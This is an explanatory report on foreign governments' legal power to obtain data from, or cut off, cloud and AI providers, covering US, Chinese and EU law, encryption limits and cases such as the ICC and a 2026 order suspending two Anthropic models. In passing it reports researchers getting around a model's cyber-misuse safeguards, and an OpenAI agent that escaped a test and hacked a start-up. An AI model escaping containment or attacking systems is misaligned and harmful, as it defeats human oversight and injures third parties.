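The act can also reach foreign companies that have a substantial connection to the United States. A French provider with offices and data centres in Virginia could well be covered. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, describes the act as covering foreign companies that have American customers, which is probably too broad, since a few customers would not give a court enough of a connection. A provider therefore doesn't have to be American to face an American order, but one headquartered in the United States has one fewer defence, because it cannot argue that American courts lack authority over it.

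A provider can object that a US warrant is too vague, is too broad, lacks a proper basis or would require it to break foreign law. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for the last objection, with a 14-day deadline, but only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the foreign law belongs to a country that has signed an agreement with the US. Britain signed the first agreement in 2019 and Australia followed, but the EU has been negotiating one for years. So a provider with a French customer has to rely on comity, a doctrine under which the judge weighs both countries' interests, the importance of the evidence and the penalties the provider might face abroad. If the judge still upholds the warrant, the provider must comply or risk fines for contempt.

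The government doesn't have to tell the customer about the warrant. The provider may, unless a judge forbids it, as judges often do during an investigation. Since 2017, Justice Department guidance has advised prosecutors to approach a business directly, instead of its cloud provider, where this would not harm the investigation. The business would then know about the demand and could contest it, but the guidance gives it no right to be approached directly.

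### Section 702

Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, US intelligence agencies do not need a warrant for each foreigner they target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets the rules for a year's surveillance, and the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews and approves it. The government then sends directives to companies, and analysts choose the targets. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that no court approves the individual targets, who must be non-Americans reasonably believed to be abroad.

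The agencies must be seeking foreign intelligence, but they don't have to suspect the target of a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information about the conduct of American foreign policy, so a trade negotiator or an energy official could qualify as a target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. A company can challenge a directive before the secret court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. The directives are classified, so customers don't learn about them.

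It is less clear how section 702 applies to data stored abroad. The Congressional Research Service calls it domestic surveillance, while Richard concludes that it covers foreigners' data held by American cloud providers even on servers outside the United States. Unlike the CLOUD Act, section 702 does not say that it applies regardless of where data is stored. But if staff in Virginia can retrieve a file from Frankfurt, the file's location may matter little in practice.

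In 2024 Congress also widened the group of companies that must help the government to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for homes, hotels and restaurants, among others. It was responding to the secret court's 2022 decision that one company, whose name the government withheld, fell outside the legal definition of a provider. The New York Times reported that the company ran data centres. The big cloud companies already met the old definition, so the change matters more for firms that rent out data-centre space and power. If a European cloud company keeps its own servers in an American company's building, the government could now try to direct that American company to help. Officials promised to use the wider definition sparingly, but the promise is not part of the law.

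Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The secret court that oversees it approved new certifications on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, and the law keeps existing certifications and directives in force until they expire a year later. NPR's McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported fears that companies would go to court and stop supplying data in the meantime, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The court upheld a similar arrangement in 2008, when an earlier law had expired and a company refused to comply.

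In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the newly elected Congress took over, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics demanded major reforms first. Their main demand is a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications in the collected data, but this wouldn't protect a hospital in Milan. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, the prevailing view is that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches doesn't cover foreigners whom the agencies target abroad.

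If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would protect an ordinary French engineer much better than before, but perhaps not a French ministry, because FISA counts foreign governments as foreign powers. The agencies could still collect intelligence abroad by their own means under Executive Order 12333, although the order doesn't let them compel companies to help.

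### China's intelligence and data laws

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help, and article 10 lets the agencies use necessary means both inside and outside China. Richard relies on an earlier Senate inquiry into TikTok, which raised the concern that articles 7 and 10 together might require Chinese companies to hand over foreigners' data.

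The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but these are internal to the state and do not require a judge. Refusal can bring a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Alibaba, though managers have other reasons to comply. Article 36 forbids organisations to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official permission. The law also applies to data handling abroad that harms China's national security or its citizens' interests.

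A demand for data in Alibaba Cloud's Frankfurt region might therefore begin with a state security officer visiting the company's headquarters in Hangzhou. The officer would need an agency's approval but no warrant. The company could complain to higher authorities if it thought the officer had exceeded his powers, but it would have no realistic prospect of getting an independent court to quash the demand. It would also have to keep the demand secret from the customer. As with an American provider, whether its staff could obtain the data would depend on who has access to the systems in Frankfurt.

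Lawyers disagree about whether Chinese law requires this. In 2018 two partners at Zhong Lun, a large Beijing law firm, wrote an opinion that Huawei submitted to American regulators. They argued that Chinese law did not let the government order Huawei to plant spying devices in its equipment, and that the intelligence law didn't extend to its foreign subsidiaries. They pointed to article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that even if they had read the statutes correctly, it would prove little, because Chinese courts don't restrain the Communist Party or the security services when important interests are at stake.

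Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreign critics have read too much into the intelligence law. He regards article 7 as a broad statement of duty rather than a detailed grant of power. But he doesn't conclude that the data is safe, because the Chinese state has many other ways to pressure a company.

The wording partly supports the narrower reading. Article 10 covers what the agencies may do abroad, and the Senate inquiry had to infer that a company's duties extend equally far. The CLOUD Act is much clearer about data held abroad. However, an American provider can challenge a demand before a judge who can reject it, and this protection matters more than how clearly the Chinese law is worded. For a Chinese provider, the practical limits are what its staff can access and how much Beijing cares about the provider's reputation with foreign customers.

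### The conflict with European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can leave a provider unable to comply with both EU law and a foreign order for data. Under article 48, a foreign order to hand over personal data has legal force only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A CLOUD Act warrant for a French customer's emails does not rest on such an agreement. For serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

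Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet* slightly overstates the conflict when it says that the GDPR makes it impossible to comply with the American or Chinese law in Europe. Article 48 leaves open other legal grounds for a transfer, including narrow exceptions for important public interests. The GDPR covers only personal data, but the EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to stop foreign governments from accessing other information, such as engineering drawings.

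The EU's highest court has also objected to American surveillance in general, striking down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020. In the second case, known as Schrems II after the Austrian activist Max Schrems, it found that American intelligence collection was disproportionate and that Europeans had no adequate legal remedy. A replacement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, so companies that have certified themselves under it, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, can still receive European data.

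China has no such arrangement. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that Chinese law protected the data well enough. TikTok appealed, saying it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data. Access by staff in China counted as a transfer even when the data was on servers elsewhere, and the regulator did not need to show that the Chinese authorities had seen any of it.

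### How often governments obtain the data

On 10 June 2025 French senators questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data the company held for schools, town halls and other public bodies. They asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass this data to the American government without French consent. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he said he could not, but that it had never happened. Microsoft would refuse requests with formal defects and comply with valid ones, and it would have to ask the American authorities for permission to tell the customer.

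Newspapers treated this as a confession, but it mostly restated the law. No company can promise to disobey the courts of its own country. Carniaux's remark that it had never happened is more informative, and a second French inquiry, this time by the National Assembly, pursued the point in May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the sworn answers of the three largest providers:

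| Provider | Answer about disclosures |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | No data from European public bodies; one case involving a private company in three years |
| Amazon Web Services | No data from businesses or governments outside the United States given to the American government |
| Google | FISA demands published only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500 |

Microsoft's president in France did not say which country had made the demand in the one private case. Amazon's representative said the company's figures included secret requests. Google's representative said that American law prevented the company from giving details and that its French staff did not have more precise information.

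These answers support the view that the risk is overstated. De Bilbao stressed that the CLOUD Act gives no general access to customers' data and that Microsoft contests demands in court. She also pointed out that the EU has created a similar power. Its e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, lets an authority in one member state order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored. French authorities alone send Google nearly 15,000 requests a year, and it answers about 80% of them. A French investigator is probably much more likely than an American one to demand a French business's data.

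Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, was not persuaded. He is hardly neutral, since he had brought the failed court challenge to the Data Privacy Framework, but he had good reason to ask how companies could count secret demands exactly, and why Congress was debating section 702 if it produced nothing. Part of the answer may be that most intelligence targets use personal email accounts, which the statements about businesses and governments don't cover, but nobody outside the companies and the agencies can check this.

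The published ranges don't help much. They start at zero, so a company with no orders can report the same range as one with several hundred. They can also count orders rather than targets, and one section 702 directive can cover a very large number of targets. French executives could deny a disclosure under oath in good faith and be wrong, because a colleague in the United States who handles classified directives may be forbidden to tell them about it.

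The companies' figures are fairly good evidence that disclosures of European business data under ordinary criminal warrants are rare, since most gag orders eventually expire and many cases reach open court. They are poor evidence about intelligence collection. There is even less evidence about Chinese providers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that Beijing never asked the company for customers' data and that he would refuse if it did, but a company that had agreed to cooperate secretly would have to say much the same.

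### What encryption prevents

Cloud providers encrypt nearly all the data they store, so nobody can read it without a key. This protects a customer if a thief steals a disk or someone taps a cable. Whether it protects against a government order depends on who holds the key. If the provider does, it can decrypt the data and hand it over.

Customers can also create and manage their own keys, but they often do so in a key service that the provider runs. Richard reports that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, does not consider encryption sufficient protection against foreign laws, partly because the keys are usually in the cloud too. A stricter arrangement keeps the keys in a device on the customer's premises or with an independent company. The provider's systems must then obtain a key whenever they open the data, and the customer can refuse to release it. But once the customer releases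 a key for processing, the data is readable in the memory of the provider's machine.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators cannot read, and it issues a signed statement of what software is running there. The customer's key system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is what the customer expects. The data is then decrypted only inside the protected area. *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South* (Sukumar, 2025) describes the technique as processing data without decrypting it, a common misunderstanding.

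| Arrangement | Can the provider read stored data? | Can it read data during processing? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider holds the keys | Yes | Yes |
| Customer holds the keys outside the cloud | No | Yes, once the customer releases the key |
| Confidential computing with customer-held keys | No | No, unless the protection fails |
| Customer encrypts everything before uploading it | No | The provider can store the data but not process it |

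De Bilbao told the deputies that Microsoft cannot supply data if the keys are in the customer's own vault or the customer uses confidential computing. These safeguards are a good defence against an ordinary warrant for stored files, but a weaker one against a government that can also demand technical help, because the provider usually supplies the surrounding software and has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from protected processors from several makers by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. The customer must also trust the chipmaker, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

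Under all of these arrangements, the provider still knows who the customer is, when and from where the customer's staff log in, how many machines they rent and how much data they move. An investigator can learn a lot from these records and often needs less legal justification to get them than to get the data itself.

### Prompts, training data and model weights

AI makes the problem harder because the cloud has to compute on the customer's data. A language model turns a prompt into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose one step multiplies 3 by 0.5 to get 1.5. If encryption has turned the 3 into 8,141, the result is 4,070.5, and decrypting that will not normally give 1.5. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it adds so much computation that providers don't ordinarily use it for large models. The model therefore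 needs readable data, even if the data is readable only inside a protected area of the chip.

Prompts can contain confidential material, such as a client's contract that a lawyer pastes in or a negotiating position that an official wants summarized. The text is in memory only briefly during processing, but many services keep prompts and answers for days or weeks to show users their history or to detect abuse. A warrant can compel the provider to hand over whatever it still has. A provider may also be unable to keep a promise to delete data. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. Customers of a European AI company are still exposed if the company runs its model on an American provider's machines.

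Training data is exposed for longer and in larger amounts. A hospital that trains a model on patient records may keep millions of them in the cloud for months. The hospital can encrypt the stored files with its own key, but it must release the key when training begins, and the machines then read the files many times.

Model weights are the most compact target. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Whoever copies the file can run the model without the developer's knowledge and may be able to recover fragments of its training data. Confidential computing can protect weights while the model runs, and recent Nvidia accelerators support it, but a developer has to set it up on every machine that handles the weights.

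A criminal warrant for model weights would usually be hard to justify, because weights are seldom evidence of a crime, except perhaps in a case of stolen trade secrets. Intelligence law is less restrictive. A 2022 executive order forbids American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allows them to do so to protect national security. Governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, so the ban gives foreign developers little protection. A president can also revoke the order without Congress.

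## Cutting off customers and countries

A home state that can make a provider hand over a customer's data can usually also make it stop serving that customer. Cut-offs are easier to study than surveillance because the customer notices at once. The United States has used this power against individuals, an international court and much of Russian business. In June 2026 it ordered an American company to withhold two AI models from every foreign national in the world.

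### The legal routes

The most common route is economic sanctions. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president can freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of targets, and American companies may not provide anyone on it with services, including email accounts and rented servers. The ban extends to any company in which listed persons together own at least 50%. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

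Most American sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies incorporated in the United States, and anyone on American soil. They usually don't bind subsidiaries incorporated abroad, except under the Cuban and Iranian programmes. In principle, Amazon's German companies could therefore keep a customer that Amazon in Seattle had to drop. But they would have to do so without help from American engineers, who would themselves be breaking the sanctions if they kept the service running. OFAC can also sanction foreign companies for supporting someone it has sanctioned, so even a provider with no American owner takes a risk.

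Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information need a licence before they leave the country or before a company reveals them to a foreigner. These export controls apply to transfers, but a customer who uses software over the internet never receives a copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such remote use is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 12 January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not passed it by the end of June. The bill would most affect foreign firms that rent advanced chips.

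BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and notes that the government doesn't publish them. They take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This makes them the fastest legal route and the one with the fewest checks.

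Some members of Congress want a more explicit power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a start-up.

### What stops at once and what keeps running

A company that decides to comply can cut off access in several technical ways, some much faster than others. The narrowest is to block one person's log-in, which colleagues notice only because their emails to that person go unanswered. When an employee signs in, the provider's identity service issues a token that other services accept for a limited time. Microsoft's tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, so a blocked user may keep working for an hour or so unless the service checks for cancelled tokens more often.

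Suspending an organisation's whole account does far more damage. The control plane refuses all new instructions, and the provider can shut down the machines that are already running or leave them on. The provider doesn't normally delete the data straight away, and AWS, for example, keeps the contents of a closed account for 90 days. But the data is little use to a customer who can't reach it, and one with no copy elsewhere can't restart its systems on another company's machines.

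Customers cut off from licences and updates can usually keep using their software for a while. Microsoft's subscription versions of Word and Excel must contact the company about once a month. If they can't, users can still open and print documents but can't edit them. Azure Local, the Microsoft cloud software that customers run on their own premises, has a similar 30-day limit. Software that a customer bought outright may run for years, but without updates it accumulates known security holes. Websites need certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and a certificate issued since March 2026 lasts at most 200 days. A customer that loses its certificate supplier must find another before its current certificate expires.

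| What the provider withdraws | What stops within hours | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One person's log-in | That person's email, files and meetings | Everyone else's work |
| An organisation's cloud account | All administration, and the rented machines if the provider shuts them down | Systems and backups held elsewhere |
| Licences | New installations | Subscription software for about a month, purchased software indefinitely |
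| Updates and support | Help from the provider's engineers | Existing software, with growing security risks |
| An AI model offered as a service | Every new request | The customer's other software, and rival models |

The control plane is the most powerful of these tools because a change made there spreads to every region that shares it. A provider could in principle use it to remove the permissions of every customer in a country. The hard part would be deciding whom to include, because a country's customers include foreign firms' local branches, local firms' foreign branches, and resellers with thousands of clients. The provider could go by billing and internet addresses, but neither reliably indicates nationality.

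### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the work of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The first target was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). He had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, and banks in Britain blocked his accounts.

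Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged a "process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial is compatible with the AP's report, because the court was the customer and Khan was one user.

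It is less clear who disconnected him. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft suspended the account in consultation with the court. Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, but maintained that the court had made the decisions about its users' access (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). If the court closed the account itself, the sanctions mattered more than Microsoft's control of the software. But the court would have had little reason to lock out its own prosecutor if Microsoft had been free to serve him.

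Microsoft also told the New York Times that it had since changed its policies, and that it did not suspend the email of four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them in June 2025. The same sanctions programme therefore led to a cut-off in one case but not the other, which suggests that companies have some choice in how they interpret their obligations.

In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs. *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (Open Source For You, 2025) puts the number of workstations at about 1,800. The supplier, ZenDiS, belongs to the German state, according to *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (Brussels Signal, 2025). Because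 the programs are open source, the court can keep running them even if the supplier withdraws.

### From one official to the whole court

OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026) added more people to its sanctions list on 18 August, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave companies until 17 September to wind up their dealings with some of them. OFAC had also allowed about a month after its June 2025 listings. Such a delay gives a target time to copy its files and find another supplier, but Khan apparently had no such time.

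In September the court decided to abandon all information systems from companies under American jurisdiction, according to the Russian technology site CNews. But later that month, CNews reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. Although ProcoliX is European and based in the same country as the court, it could lose its bank, its American software and its chip supplies if OFAC listed it. Sanctions can therefore reach a provider of any nationality that depends on American suppliers, though only by threat.

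On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) as a whole. AFP's *US sanctions* (2026) described the measures as a threat to the court's ability to operate, and Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) reported that Washington had given the court and its supporters a six-month ultimatum. On their own, the sanctions would have required every American software company to stop serving the court.

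However, the Treasury issued an unpublicised licence on the same day as the sanctions, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). The licence lets American IT companies continue to provide, develop and maintain business software for the court, and it has no end date. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish newspaper report from November, nevertheless lists the blocking of Microsoft's services among the effects of the sanctions. The account of the licence is more specific and probably right about the law, but a licence permits companies to serve the court without obliging them to. A claim in September that Microsoft had already stopped working with the court came from one defence lawyer, cited by the Russian agency TASS and then by Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026). Neither the company nor the court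 appears to have confirmed it.

If the licence works as de Volkskrant described, the United States can sanction an organisation without shutting down its computers. The court can keep its American software unless the Treasury revokes the licence, which it can do at any time. This gives the United States leverage during the six months of the ultimatum.

### A refinery in India

Nayara Energy owns a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat and thousands of filling stations. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, held 49.13% of it when the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. On 22 July, Microsoft suspended Nayara's access to its email and to the Teams meeting software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service two days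 later, before the court ruled.

Microsoft is an American company and Nayara is an Indian one, but the sanctions came from the EU. The United States hadn't sanctioned Nayara. Even when it sanctioned Rosneft that October, the sanctions didn't automatically extend to Nayara, because Rosneft's 49.13% stake was just below the 50% threshold. EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU and business done there, and Microsoft has subsidiaries and extensive business in the EU. Governments other than a provider's home state can therefore cause a cut-off, because a multinational also has staff, assets and revenue in other large markets.

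The eight days also show how exposed a customer can be when it uses one company for all its communication. The refinery kept running, but employees lost their normal means of reaching one another and the firm's business partners. Nayara had the advantages of a functioning court nearby and a government that wanted the refinery open.

### Russia, in stages

The largest cut-off so far, of Russian customers, took more than two years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft suspended all new sales of its products and services in Russia (Microsoft, 2023), and Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Most existing customers kept their service unless they were on a sanctions list. None of the three companies had a cloud region in Russia to close.

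Legal bans on serving ordinary Russian companies came later. In December 2023 the EU prohibited the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and Russian companies, and set a deadline of 20 March 2024 for existing contracts. As the deadline approached, the Russian reseller Softline told customers that Microsoft would cut off their access to dozens of its cloud products.

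The United States followed on 12 June 2024 with a ban that took effect three months later. American persons could no longer provide anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services, or with IT support or cloud-based services for business-management, design and manufacturing software, such as the systems factories use to plan production. The Commerce Department also restricted exports of the software itself. The ban had exceptions, including one for Russian subsidiaries of American companies, and other rules continued to protect ordinary internet communication, such as email.

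Russia coped reasonably well, because firms kept using installed copies of Windows, Oracle and SAP without official support and moved other work to Russian providers such as Yandex. This is weak evidence about what would happen elsewhere, because Russia had large technology companies of its own, had never depended heavily on American data centres, and had more than two years' warning. A country whose hospitals and tax office run on American clouds would suffer much more from the same ban, especially if it came suddenly.

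The United States has imposed broader embargoes on smaller markets. American providers have long refused most business from Cuba, Iran and North Korea. After the United States embargoed Russian-occupied Crimea in December 2014, Google and Apple closed the accounts of businesses and developers there within weeks. These places had used little American cloud computing. No government has yet ordered a provider to cut off an entire country that relied on it for essential services.

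### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic considered the finding minor and later reported that several less capable models could do the same things.

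Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. In export law, "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States, so the order applied to a programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign researchers in San Francisco.

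Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address roughly indicates a person's location but not their citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software, which may combine requests from thousands of people. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) called selective enforcement impractical on a service that so many customers share. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, but kept its other models available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow problem.

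Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and had promised to give government testers earlier access to future models.

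### Whether access to a model is an export

The order rested on an uncertain reading of the law. The letter cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about goods that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That rule gives BIS some reason to worry about Chinese users, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

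A more basic problem is that Anthropic hadn't sent the models anywhere. The weights stayed on its servers, or on those of its cloud partners, while users sent questions and received answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States does count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt doesn't release a model, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code.

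The government could have replied that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, because a user who collects enormous numbers of answers can train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build cyberweapons. This argument is more plausible, but it would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking a student's essay questions.

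The Russian ban already covers some cloud services, but sanctions law may not be a better basis for restricting access to AI models. IEEPA doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and, according to the Harvard essay, could arguably include a model and its answers.

No judge ruled on whether the order was legal. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for its legal and factual basis in a letter that the office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The order may well have exceeded the government's powers, but it remained in effect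 for 18 days because Anthropic complied within hours and courts take weeks. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before releasing a model.

### Withdrawing a model and closing a region

The June order affected a service that customers can reach only through its provider. A company that buys software on a disc has a copy, and one that rents a server can keep a backup. A company that uses an AI model over the internet has no copy of the model, not even an old version, so it loses access as soon as the provider refuses its requests.

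The suspension applied wherever the models ran, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, through which Anthropic also sold them. A bank in Frankfurt would have lost Fable 5 even if a German data centre had processed all its requests. Anthropic was subject to the order because it is American, and the order itself distinguished between users by citizenship.

Closing a cloud region would still be much more serious than suspending a model. A hospital that lost Fable 5 kept its patient records, appointment system and other software, and could send its requests to a different model, often after changing some settings and repeating its tests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models and reroute it. This is tedious but takes only days for a simple tool,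 whereas moving all of a hospital's computing to a new provider can take months or years. A provider can withdraw a model everywhere remotely, but a region stands on foreign soil, where the host state may seize the machines or protect the staff.

Customers can easily replace a model only if a comparable one is available. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of Mythos set back the cyber capabilities of American allies, which suggests that some defenders had no good substitute. Customers could protect themselves by keeping an open-weight model on their own machines, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. However, they would have to use a less capable model.

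### Whether China has done the same

There is no public record of the Chinese government ordering Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent to cut off a foreign cloud customer, but it has laws that might allow it to do so. The 2020 Export Control Law covers technologies and services as well as goods. The 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government forbid organisations within Chinese territory from doing business with anyone it lists. That law clearly applies to Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou, and less clearly to its subsidiary in Singapore. As with American sanctions, a subsidiary that relies on engineers at headquarters couldn't easily operate without them.

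In the nearest precedent, China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan, in October 2024. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone for several months. Beijing is evidently willing to cut off an individual foreign company. It may have refrained from doing this with cloud services because Chinese providers have few customers abroad whose loss of service would serve a political purpose, and are still trying to win the trust of new ones. The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence for China than for the United States, because Chinese officials could give an instruction by telephone, and the provider could blame a technical fault or decline to renew a contract.

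### Serving domestic customers first

A government could also harm foreign customers without naming any of them. If AI compute were scarce, the United States might order its providers to serve American users first. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and fill them before all others when national defence requires it. The act covers services as well as goods, and has long defined national defence broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress renews the main powers only for limited periods, so the president could issue such an order only while they were in force.

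Suppose a provider has 100 units of computing capacity, American customers want 80 and foreign customers want 40. If it rations everyone equally, each group gets 100/120, or 83%, of what it wants, so foreign customers receive about 33 units. If it serves Americans first, they get all 80 units and foreign customers get the remaining 20, half of what they wanted. Giving Americans priority therefore increases the foreign customers' shortfall from one-sixth to one-half, even if nobody has sanctioned them.

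Customers would have little legal protection. Cloud contracts don't usually guarantee extra capacity unless the customer has reserved it, and the act shields companies from damages if they break other contracts to comply. A priority order probably couldn't directly claim machines in a foreign data centre, but a provider could fill American orders at home and move other work to its regions abroad, leaving less room for local customers.

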